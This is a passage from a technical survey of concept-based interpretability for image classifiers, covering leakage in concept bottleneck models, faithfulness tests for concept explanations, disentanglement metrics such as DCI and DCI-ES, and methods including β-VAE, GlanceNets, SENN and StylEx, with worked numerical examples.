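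If the four rows of the table are equally likely, the uncertainty about the class is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of attribute 1 removes 0.31 bits, and knowing the score removes all 0.81. The difference is 0.50 bits, so the leakage is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Interconcept leakage* makes the same comparison between two attributes:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(*H*(ĉᵢ)*H*(ĉⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)/√(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ))).

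In the table, the true attributes are independent, so the second term is zero. But whenever attribute 1 is absent, one can still determine attribute 2 from the score for attribute 1. If the score for attribute 2 is either 0 or 1, this leakage is about 0.41.

Checking attribute accuracy is not enough to detect leakage. On a dataset of computer-generated 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted every attribute and every class correctly. When they replaced each model's attribute scores with the true values, one model's accuracy did not drop. The accuracy of the other, trained with less weight on the attributes, fell to 67 points below that of a rule trained on the true values.

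Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For interconcept leakage, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 but was not always significant. Both measures require true attribute labels, which label-free models usually lack.

A set that is too small also causes leakage. When Parisini and colleagues kept only 22 of 112 bird attributes, the true values allowed 83.6% accuracy, down from 100% with the full set. Training can then improve accuracy by putting the missing information into the remaining scores. Models with incomplete sets leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons across five datasets. A rule that is too simple also led to more leakage, in seven of nine comparisons, since the scores can make up for what the rule can't express. Adding attributes can therefore reduce the leakage in each score, even as it makes it easier for the whole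 set to fit the classes regardless of the attributes' names.

### A bottleneck in name only

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that leakage is so common because the usual training objective does nothing to prevent it. The objective rewards each score for making its attribute predictable and all the scores together for making the class predictable, but it doesn't penalise a score for containing information beyond its attribute. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

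The paper adds a third term that penalises any information in a score beyond its attribute. For yes-or-no attributes, the term is a squared distance that pulls the score towards 3 when the attribute is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Two woodpeckers with red heads should then get the same score for "red head", even if the photographs differ in every other way. A constant γ sets the penalty's weight. Training also adds random noise to the scores.

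To test this, the researchers withheld some of the labeled properties and measured how much the scores revealed about them beyond what the true attributes reveal. The table gives this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the withheld properties, for an ordinary bottleneck model and for one with the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
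|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals with attributes | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first row, the task was to name an object's shape, and the only attributes were its colour and size. These give almost no information about which of the four shapes it is, so a model without leakage should do little better than 25%. The ordinary bottleneck model got every shape right, so nearly all of its accuracy must have come through leakage. The remedy lowered accuracy to 30.1%, as it should if it removes leakage.

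On the same shapes, a weak penalty cut the measured leakage to 2.5% but left accuracy at 100%. The measurement covered only the colours of the floor and wall, so it missed the information about shape that remained in the scores. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty barely reduced leakage, and the researchers say that removing it completely is still difficult when the images vary a lot.

A simpler remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the rule uses it. Parisini and colleagues treat models that do this and train their two stages separately as free of leakage by construction. But rounding can't fully solve the problem for large sets with unreliable names, because the pattern of yeses and noes also carries information. When Yan and colleagues marked each photograph's eight highest-scoring attributes as present and all others in the full GPT-3 list as absent, a linear layer still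 identified 36.22% of birds, compared with 31.67% when it used graded scores from a fixed set of eight.

### What happens when people correct the attributes

If a model uses its attributes as their names suggest, correcting a wrong attribute should help. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images of two fictional types of cartoon robots. A known rule determines each robot's type from body parts such as the feet.

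A standard bottleneck model trained on exactly the attributes in the rule improved from 84.5% to 92.0% accuracy when the researchers corrected all its uncertain attributes. Corrections lowered accuracy for models with machine-generated attributes or labels. A label-free model with attributes from a language model fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Another, with body-part attributes that CLIP had labelled for training, fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, on a task where guessing gets about half right. Two newer designs using the language model's attributes started higher, but fell from 83.0% to 68.7% and from 84.5% to 70.5%. A third, the concept embedding model, which represents each attribute by a list of numbers instead of one score, stayed at about 85%, partly because it needed corrections on only about 5% of the robots.

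Skirzyński and colleagues then rounded the models' scores to 0 or 1. This changed no answer, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, which they attribute to leakage. A rule trained on fractional scores may handle zeros and ones badly, which might explain part of the fall. But the models with well-chosen attributes gained more from true values than from their own rounded answers, and accuracy also dropped on two real datasets with automatically chosen attributes.

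The concept embedding model's stability isn't good evidence that its attributes represent the concepts they are named after. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such models classified birds with essentially the same accuracy after up to 90% of their attributes were removed.

### Testing faithfulness with random explanations

To measure how well the attributes in a post-hoc explanation explain a network, researchers need a rule that turns the attributes back into the network's output. If the rule is flexible enough, it can make up for meaningless attributes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) proposes a simple check on such measures, which is that an explanation with random attributes should score as less faithful than a correct one.

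Kumar and Ahuja explained an image classifier for about 100 kinds of object in three ways. The first explanation copied the classifier's final layer, so it was perfect. The second kept those attributes but gave them random importances, and the third made everything random. They scored all three with measures from two earlier explanation methods, ConceptSHAP and ICE, and with their new measure, SURF. The table shows how often the output rebuilt from each explanation had the same top class as the classifier's output.

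| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's measure ranks the three cases in reverse order. It uses a small neural network with about a million parameters to rebuild the classifier's internal representation from the attributes, and when the attributes were random, the network did most of the rebuilding. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the network with a different loss, the score was about 6% in all three cases, so the measure could not distinguish them. ICE's measure detects random attributes but doesn't account for the attributes' importances, so it misses the second case.

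SURF multiplies each attribute's score by its importance and adds up the results, with nothing to train. Agreement on the top class falls only slightly when the importances are random, so SURF also compares the probabilities of all the classes. The error on this comparison, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), rises from 0 to 0.862 and then 0.883. The error of 0 follows from SURF's design, because its rule has the same form as the layer it explains, which is also why it only works on a network's final layer.

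Many researchers instead delete an explanation's highest-ranked attributes and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja did not test these measures with their check, but they argue that setting an attribute to zero may not remove it cleanly. It may also produce an internal state that no real image would, where the classifier's behaviour is hard to interpret.

They then applied SURF to seven existing methods, with five attributes per class. ICE's explanations matched the classifier's top class on 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628. The lowest error, 0.195, came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. With more attributes, four methods barely improved or got worse, and only two improved steadily before levelling off.

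### What accuracy is evidence for

High accuracy from a large set shows that the scores together preserve what a linear rule needs to separate the classes, but it is very weak evidence that any one attribute means what its name suggests. The natural control is a random set of the same size, with the same limit on how many attributes each class can use. Against that control, GPT-3's wording adds at most about 3 points of accuracy on birds with 512 attributes, and about 11 with four.

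The attribute names in a large set could still be accurate, since meaningful attributes fit the classes at least as easily as random ones. To find out, researchers have to test the attributes directly, by comparing their scores with human labels or by correcting the scores and checking whether the predictions improve.

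## What it means for attributes to be disentangled, and how it is measured

Two attribute sets can hold the same information but give explanations of very different lengths. The mixtures in the random-layer theorem, for example, can reproduce any class score, but doing so usually takes all 512 of them. Attributes that each respond to one factor give shorter explanations, as long as the model's decision depends on only a few factors.

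### One attribute or two for the same model

Suppose images vary in two factors, an object's size *a* and its brightness *b*, and a model's score for some class is 3*a*. With *a* and *b* as the attributes, the explanation has one line. Now replace them with the mixtures

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

The mixtures keep all the information, because *a* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2. Any weighted sum of *a* and *b* is also a weighted sum of *u* and *v*, so a linear rule has the same expressive power with either set. But the score 3*a* becomes 2.12*u* + 2.12*v*, and the explanation now has two lines. Here are two images that differ only in brightness:

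| Image | *a* | *b* | Contribution of *a* | Contribution of *u* | Contribution of *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Brighter | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 | 3 |

The mixed explanation is longer, and it is also misleading because both contributions change with brightness, which has no effect on this model. A reader would have to notice that the changes cancel out.

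The gap grows with the number of factors. Suppose there are 100 factors and 100 mixtures, and every mixture contains every factor with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Explaining a model that depends on a single factor takes one disentangled attribute or all 100 mixed ones. If the factors are independent and vary equally, the best rule with only five mixed attributes captures 5% of the variance in the model's score. In general, explaining a model that depends on *s* of *n* factors takes *s* disentangled attributes but usually *n* mixed ones, or at most *s* × *g* if the mixing happens only within groups of *g* factors. Mixing changes the number of attributes the explanation uses, but not the size of the attribute set, *k*.

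The advantage reverses if the model depends on the mixtures. Explaining a model whose score is 3*u* takes one mixed attribute but two disentangled ones. The case for disentanglement therefore relies on most decisions depending on few of the underlying factors.

### Disentangled attributes and sparse rules

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) works out what follows from this assumption. The paper calls a set of attributes disentangled if there are as many attributes as factors and each attribute is a rescaled copy of a different factor. It compares this set with one of the same size whose attributes, like *u* and *v*, are linear mixtures of the factors that a linear map can turn back into the factors.

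If the rule can use every attribute, the best-fitting linear rule makes the same predictions from both sets. If it can use only ℓ attributes and the label depends on ℓ factors through a linear rule, the disentangled set still allows that rule. The mixed set may need more than ℓ attributes to express it, in which case the limit lowers accuracy.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with 100 factors, five of which determined the label. They fitted linear rules to the factors themselves and to random mixtures of them, using either a lasso penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero, or a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. With the lasso and disentangled attributes, 25 training examples were enough to explain more than half the variance in the label, while every other combination explained almost none. The lasso reached its best performance with 50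 examples when the attributes were disentangled and 150 when they were mixed. With the ridge penalty, disentangling the attributes made no difference. The benefit was also smaller when 80 of the 100 factors mattered, and with enough data all the methods did about equally well.

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Imagine an unlimited number of tasks that share one set of attributes, each with its own linear rule. Each rule may use at most as many attributes as the number of factors its task depends on. If the rules still fit every task perfectly, the attributes must be disentangled. The proof assumes that each label depends on the factors through a linear rule, and that:

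- the distribution of the labels determines the output of that rule;
- no weighted sum of the factors is zero for every input;
- the tasks' weights, taken together, cover every direction in the space of factors;
- among tasks that use the same factors, the weights vary freely instead of sticking to a few fixed values or ratios;
- for each factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others.

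The factors don't have to be independent, which is useful because real factors, such as a bird's size and bill length, often aren't.

The condition about fixed values is easy to overlook, and the paper has a counterexample. Suppose the only tasks are to predict *a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*. Now take three mixed attributes *p*, *q* and *r* such that

*a* = 3*p* − *q* − *r*, *b* = −*p* + *q* + 3*r*, *c* = *p* + 3*q* + *r*.

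The three labels are then 2*p* + 2*r*, 4*p* + 2*q* and 4*q* + 4*r*. Each task uses two attributes with either set, so sparsity does not favor *a*, *b* and *c*. A task with different weights, such as *a* + 2*b*, would favor them, because it equals *p* + *q* + 5*r* and so needs all three mixed attributes.

The researchers trained attributes on computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes with six factors, with and without a penalty that favors sparse rules, and measured the average correlation between each factor and its matching attribute. When the factors were independent, the average was 0.99 with the sparsity penalty and 0.63 without any penalty. With the sparsity penalty, it was still 0.96 when the factors had correlations of 0.9. But the sparsity penalty did poorly when every task depended on all six factors, as the theory would suggest.

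### Scoring a set of attributes

In practice, attributes are rarely perfectly disentangled or completely mixed, so researchers need to score how disentangled they are. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposes three scores, which later papers call DCI: disentanglement, completeness (or compactness) and informativeness.

The method requires data with known factors. For each factor, it trains a regressor to predict that factor from all the attribute scores, and records how much each attribute matters to the prediction. These numbers form an importance matrix *R*, with a row for each attribute and a column for each factor. With a lasso regressor, *R*ᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of attribute *i* in predicting factor *j*. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use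 the attribute. Here is an invented matrix for three attributes and two factors:

| | Colour | Size | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Attribute 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Attribute 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Compactness | 1 | 0.14 | |

*Disentanglement* is a score for each row. Divide the row by its sum to get proportions *P*ᵢⱼ, and subtract their entropy from 1:

*D*ᵢ = 1 − *H*(*P*ᵢ).

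The entropy uses logarithms to base *n*, the number of factors, so it runs from 0 to 1. For attribute 1, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47, so the score is about 0.53. This is a strict scale, since attribute 1 has 90% of its importance on one factor. The overall score is an average that weights each row by its total importance, and here it is about 0.75.

*Compactness* applies the same calculation to each column, with *k* as the base of the logarithm. Only attribute 1 helps to predict colour, so colour scores 1. Size scores 0.14 because all three attributes help to predict it, even though attributes 2 and 3 respond only to size. A reader could understand attributes 2 and 3 but would have to look at both.

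*Informativeness* is how accurately the regressors predict the factors. It needs a separate score because it can be high even when disentanglement and compactness are both 0. For example, a linear regressor recovers *a* and *b* perfectly from the mixtures *u* and *v*, even though *u* and *v* matter equally for both factors.

An attribute that predicts nothing gets no weight in the overall disentanglement score, so adding useless attributes to a set does not lower that score. It also raises compactness, because the base of the logarithm grows with *k*. Adding seven useless attributes to the table would raise the compactness of size from 0.14 to 0.59, so compactness scores are hard to compare between sets with different numbers of attributes.

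The score for a single attribute can also be wrong, because *R* measures which attributes help predict a factor, not which factors an attribute depends on. Suppose the attributes are *a* + *b* and *b*. A linear regressor finds *a* by subtracting the second from the first, and takes *b* directly from the second. The sum is important only for *a* and scores 1, while the pure attribute *b* is equally important for both factors and scores 0. The overall score does reflect the mixing, at about 0.41 if the factors are independent and have equal variance.

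Scores also depend on the regressor. Eastwood and Williams compared four methods that each learned ten attributes from computer-generated pictures of a teapot, with two viewing angles and three colour levels as the factors. One method, a variational autoencoder, scored 0.67 for disentanglement with the lasso and 0.86 with random forests. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses gradient-boosted trees, so its scores are not directly comparable with either of these.

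Compactness can be low for a good reason. The teapot's horizontal angle wraps around at 360°, so views at 1° and 359° are nearly identical, and no single number can represent the angle without a jump. InfoGAN, the method with the best disentanglement scores, spread this angle over three attributes, two of which resembled its sine and cosine.

The larger limitation is that someone has to know the factors. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with factors fixed in advance. Even then, more than one set of factors may fit the data. If *a* and *b* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then so are *u* and *v*, and no one can tell which pair is the original from data that depend on them linearly. Eastwood and Williams accept that disentanglement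 and compactness scores are invalid in that case.

### Few attributes with a complicated rule, or many with a simple one

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) adds two measures to DCI. *Explicitness* measures how complicated the regressor has to be, and *size* measures how large the representation is.

To measure explicitness, they train a series of regressors, or read-outs, of increasing capacity to predict a factor from the attributes. Capacity might be the depth of a decision tree or the number of parameters in a neural network. They plot the loss against capacity and find the area *A* between this curve and the lowest loss these attributes reach. They then compare *A* with the area *B* of a triangle, which corresponds to a loss that falls in a straight line from guessing at the smallest capacity to the best possible loss at the largest:

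explicitness = 1 − *A*/*B*.

Suppose the capacities are 1, 2 and 3, guessing has a loss of 1, and the best possible loss is 0. Then *B* = 1. If the losses for one attribute set are 0.2, 0 and 0, then *A* = 0.1 and explicitness is 0.9. If the losses for a second set are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, then *A* = 1 and explicitness is 0. Both sets contain full information about the factor, but extracting all of it from the second requires the most complicated read-out.

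The size score is the number of factors divided by the number of attributes, *n*/*k*, so it falls as attributes are added. Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into *k* numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used photographs of objects on a robot arm, which varied in seven factors. Informativeness here is one minus the loss, so higher is better.

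| Attributes (*k*) | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of attributes from 5 to 10 adds information. Going beyond 10 adds almost none, but it makes the factors easier to extract, mainly because linear read-outs do much better. A small set can therefore preserve nearly all the information and still need a more complicated rule than a large set. Explicitness should be read alongside informativeness because it is measured relative to the best result each set achieves. In the first row, five attributes score slightly better on explicitness than seven or ten, but their best result is worse.

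Larger sets of attributes score higher on explicitness partly because of how capacity is measured. For neural networks, capacity counts only the parameters beyond those of a linear read-out, and a linear read-out of 500 attributes has about fifty times as many weights as one of 10. Eastwood and colleagues point out this advantage of larger sets. High explicitness therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will be a short list of attributes, since a simple rule may still use all 500.

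A representation can score low on disentanglement but high on explicitness. When Eastwood and colleagues mixed the seven true factors almost evenly, the mixtures scored 0.13 for disentanglement but 1.0 for explicitness with neural-network read-outs, which start from a linear rule. With random forests, explicitness fell to 0.72, presumably because each split in a tree uses only one attribute, so approximating a weighted sum takes many splits. The claim that mixing leaves expressive power unchanged therefore holds for linear rules but not for shallow trees.

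The researchers also tested which scores predict how useful a set of attributes is. Across 30 sets and 14 tasks, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear rules, and disentanglement had a much weaker one. The weaker correlation fits the results of Lachapelle and colleagues, because disentanglement should help most when a task depends on few factors and the rule may use few attributes. In these tests, the linear rules could use every attribute, and seven of the tasks depended on all the factors.

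### Separate factors that people can't name

A high disentanglement score doesn't mean that people can understand the attributes. Pixels make poor explanations, yet in the tests by Eastwood and colleagues, the raw pixels of the robot-arm photographs scored 0.84 with random forests, more than twice the score of a method designed to disentangle factors. Perhaps the forests relied on pixels that each revealed only one factor, such as the background colour.

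The factors may also be unfamiliar. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, gives the example of share prices. The best single factor for predicting them might be a complicated blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. This blend would be a perfectly disentangled attribute with no name, and people would find three separate attributes easier to understand, even though they make the explanation longer.

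*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) defines interpretability as *alignment* between a model's attributes and factors that people understand. Alignment has two conditions. The first is disentanglement, which means that fixing one factor is enough to fix the attribute, whatever values the other factors take. The second is monotonicity, which means that the attribute always rises or always falls as its factor increases.

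The second condition excludes attributes that scramble the order of a factor's values. Suppose an attribute has the values 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 for objects of size 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. It depends only on size, and a flexible read-out can recover the size exactly, but a reader who sees the attribute rise can't tell whether the object got bigger or smaller. Marconato and colleagues estimate alignment with a linear version of DCI and separately report how well the linear regressor fits. It would fit poorly for this attribute.

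Alignment doesn't require compactness. Several attributes may depend on the same factor, since a person can trace each of them back to it, although the explanation gets longer. The definition also allows for factors that people don't understand, as long as they don't affect the attributes used in the explanation.

Mixing is not always harmful either. In the example with *u* and *v*, a mixture of size and brightness has no ordinary name. But if *a* and *b* are an object's horizontal and vertical position, *u* and *v* are its positions along two diagonals, which are easy to understand. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the ban on mixing as a cautious rule.

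Alignment on the training images may not extend to unfamiliar ones. In one test, the researchers trained two attributes to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, then measured how well these attributes predicted whether other digits were odd or even. This leakage, scored from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect prediction), was about 28% for a concept bottleneck model. For the researchers' own model, it was about 30% without a component that rejects unfamiliar images and about 2% with it.

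The 2022 definition assumes that some of the true factors are also concepts people use. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) drops this assumption and compares the attributes with a particular person's own concepts. Most people don't know the biological processes that truly cause an apple to look ripe, but almost everyone understands redness, which doesn't cause the apple's appearance. A colour-blind person may be unable to see a difference that is a real factor in the image.

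The test for disentanglement can be described as a game in which a person has a knob for each of their concepts and watches the attributes while turning one knob at a time. If an attribute changes with only one knob, and in a consistent direction, the person can safely give it that concept's name. The result depends on the person. For example, "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Labels from an existing dataset may not be enough to tell whether an attribute matches a person's concept, because the labelers may have meant something different by the same name.

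## Learning disentangled attributes and the limits of doing so

Most image collections have no labels for the underlying factors, so researchers first tried to learn disentangled attributes from the images alone. The best-known method is *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE).

### The β-VAE objective

A VAE has two networks. The encoder turns an image *x* into a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each of *k* attributes, then draws each attribute's score at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The decoder rebuilds the image from the scores, *z*. Training maximises

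E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it is high when the reconstruction is good. The second is a penalty. It measures how far the encoder's distributions for this image, *q*, are from a fixed reference, *p*, in which the scores are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one attribute, the divergence is

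½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1),

and the total is the sum over all *k* attributes. An attribute with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but its score is pure noise. To carry information, its mean has to differ between images or its noise has to shrink, and both increase the penalty. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, therefore treat the divergence as an upper limit on how much information the scores carry about an image.

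The constant β sets how heavily the training objective penalizes that information. At β = 1 the method is an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues used values from 5 for pictures of chairs to 250 for photographs of celebrities.

In a simplified case, the effect of β follows from a short calculation. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, the factors are independent and normally distributed, each factor changes different pixels, and the decoder assumes pixel noise with a variance of 1. If a factor accounts for an amount *a* of the variance in the pixels, the best model spends ½ ln(*a*/β) nats on it when *a* is greater than β, and nothing otherwise. Here are three invented factors, with *a* = 100 for position, 10 for size and 2 for rotation:

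| β | Nats for position | Nats for size | Nats for rotation | Informative attributes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 |

A larger β leaves fewer informative attributes and makes the reconstruction worse. β controls the same trade-off between size and fidelity as λ in LIME.

Burgess and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. On pictures of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four attributes, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. They then gave a model the true factors of some simple white shapes and gradually raised the total information it could use. Below 5 nats, it used only position. Its reconstructions also had the right size at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8.

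They also suggest why a β-VAE tends to separate factors. Some factors improve the reconstruction more than others, so the best encoding represents those factors more precisely. Because the encoder adds noise to each score independently, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different attributes. In the simplified case above, this works because the three values of *a* differ. If two factors had the same value, attributes that mixed them would work just as well.

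To avoid the loss in reconstruction quality, Burgess and colleagues replace the penalty with γ|KL − *C*|, where γ is a constant, and raise the target *C* during training. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) builds on this idea by combining a rising target with a separate penalty on dependence between attributes.

The order in which factors appear is a problem for explanations because a model may leave out a factor that matters to the decision. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a model with a tight limit on information ignores the factor that matters least to the reconstruction. In a medical image, that factor could be a small lesion, which may change very few pixels and still decide the diagnosis.

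### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find disentangled attributes from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be reversibly transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that each depend on every factor but have the same joint distribution. A process that generates images from the new variables can first undo the transformation, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities. Even with unlimited images, then, a method can't determine which variables are the real factors, and attributes that separate one set of variables will mix the other.

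The earlier rotation of *a* and *b* into *u* and *v* is an example for normally distributed factors. The theorem also covers factors whose distribution a simple rotation would change. Suppose size and brightness are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair as before, and convert back. A size of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5 then become 0.82 and 0.82. Raising only the brightness to 0.9 changes both new variables, to 0.97 and 0.50.

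A method could still succeed in practice if it happens to favour the right solution, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may do so naturally on real data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points. Method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

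No measure that works without labels reliably identified the well-disentangled models, so someone without labels could train one and not recognise it. Reusing the settings that scored best on one dataset didn't help much either. When both the dataset and the disentanglement score changed, those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using several kinds of extra information. The most direct kind is labels for the factors in a small share of the images. Researchers can also use pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, groups of images that share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or the results of acting on a scene. The sparse rules of Lachapelle and colleagues also rely on labels, which come from many tasks that each depend on few factors. When explaining a classifier, researchers can also use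 its outputs, since these show which changes to an image matter.

### Building separate attributes into a classifier

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a classifier that learns its own attributes, and set three requirements for them:

- *Fidelity* means that the attributes preserve the relevant information in the input. (This differs from fidelity to a model's output.) A decoder has to rebuild the input from the attribute scores.
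- *Diversity* means that a few non-overlapping attributes are enough to describe each input. Training encourages this with a sparsity penalty.
- *Grounding* means that people can understand each attribute immediately. The explanation shows the training examples with the highest scores for it.

The class score is a sum of terms θᵢ(*x*)*h*ᵢ(*x*), where *h*ᵢ is an attribute's score and θᵢ its weight. The definition also requires the number of attributes, *k*, to be small, but how small depends on the application.

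Unlike in the earlier models, a neural network computes new weights for each input, so a small *k* does little to limit expressive power. A model could have one attribute that always scores 1 and use a deep network's output as its weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola exclude this case with a stability condition. Near any input, the weights may change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the attribute scores, so if the scores never change, the weights can't either. Training approximates this condition with a penalty. A stronger penalty makes the model more stable but lowers accuracy.

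When the method used only a handful of attributes for handwritten digits, one seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly in 7s, and another to stylised 2s. But the method uses no attribute labels, and Marconato and colleagues argue that this makes it subject to the limits set by the impossibility result. Sparsity can keep attributes from overlapping without making them meaningful. *Q-SENN* (2023), which presents a successor, also criticises the original method for low accuracy and for not extending to datasets more complex than handwritten digits.

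GlanceNets, the method of Marconato and colleagues, add attribute labels to a β-VAE. The encoder produces two groups of scores, and a linear classifier uses only the first. The decoder uses both, so the second group can hold details that the reconstruction needs but people can't interpret, without making the explanation longer. The training objective adds two terms to that of β-VAE, one for predicting the class and one for matching the first group of scores to the attribute labels, and replaces the single reference distribution with a separate cluster for each class.

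Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on three datasets, with attribute labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14. On the two computer-generated datasets, 1% of the labels was enough for high alignment. On photographs of celebrities, both methods did poorly with so few labels. With all the labels, GlanceNets did better by almost 8 points.

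As with the handwritten digits, disentanglement alone did not prevent leakage. In a second test, the training images showed white shapes near a single position, and the task was to classify shapes elsewhere by their position. Leakage was 80% for the bottleneck model and 98% for a GlanceNet without its rejection step. With that step, leakage was negligible because the model rejected nearly all the test images. This step rejects any image that is too far from every class cluster or that the decoder reconstructs badly.

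GlanceNets match each labelled attribute to one factor. *CoLiDR* (2024) instead combines several disentangled factors into each attribute, which suits properties that no single factor captures.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Editing attributes in images can also explain a trained classifier. If enlarging a cat's pupils lowers the classifier's score for "cat", the classifier's output depends on pupil size. This inference holds only if the edit changes nothing else, so the method requires disentangled attributes.

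*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents a method of this kind, StylEx. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator whose many internal "style" numbers often control one visual property each. A generator trained only to make realistic images may leave out details that the classifier depends on. StylEx therefore trains the generator together with an encoder, gives the generator the classifier's output for each image, and penalises reconstructions that the classifier scores differently from the original.

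A search then raises and lowers each style number in many images and selects the number with the largest average effect on the classifier. It sets aside the images where that change had a large effect and repeats the process on the rest. To explain one image, StylEx adds the most effective edit at each step until the predicted class changes.

The researchers tested how often this happened on 1,000 images, using at most ten attributes. The last column gives the results for a generator trained without the classifier.

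| Classifier | Answers changed | Without the classifier in training |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 100% | 0.0% |

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to change 94% of the classifier's answers. Signs of disease in retinal images are small, and the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes. β-VAE has the same weakness, and including the classifier in training fixed it here. The percentages show that a few edits are enough to change an answer, but they don't measure how much of the classifier's behaviour those attributes reproduce.

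In a user study, people could tell the attributes apart. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right 91.6% of the time for leaves, 93.3% for cats and dogs, 96% for perceived gender and 98.3% for perceived age, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for attributes from an earlier method ranged from 65% to 91%.

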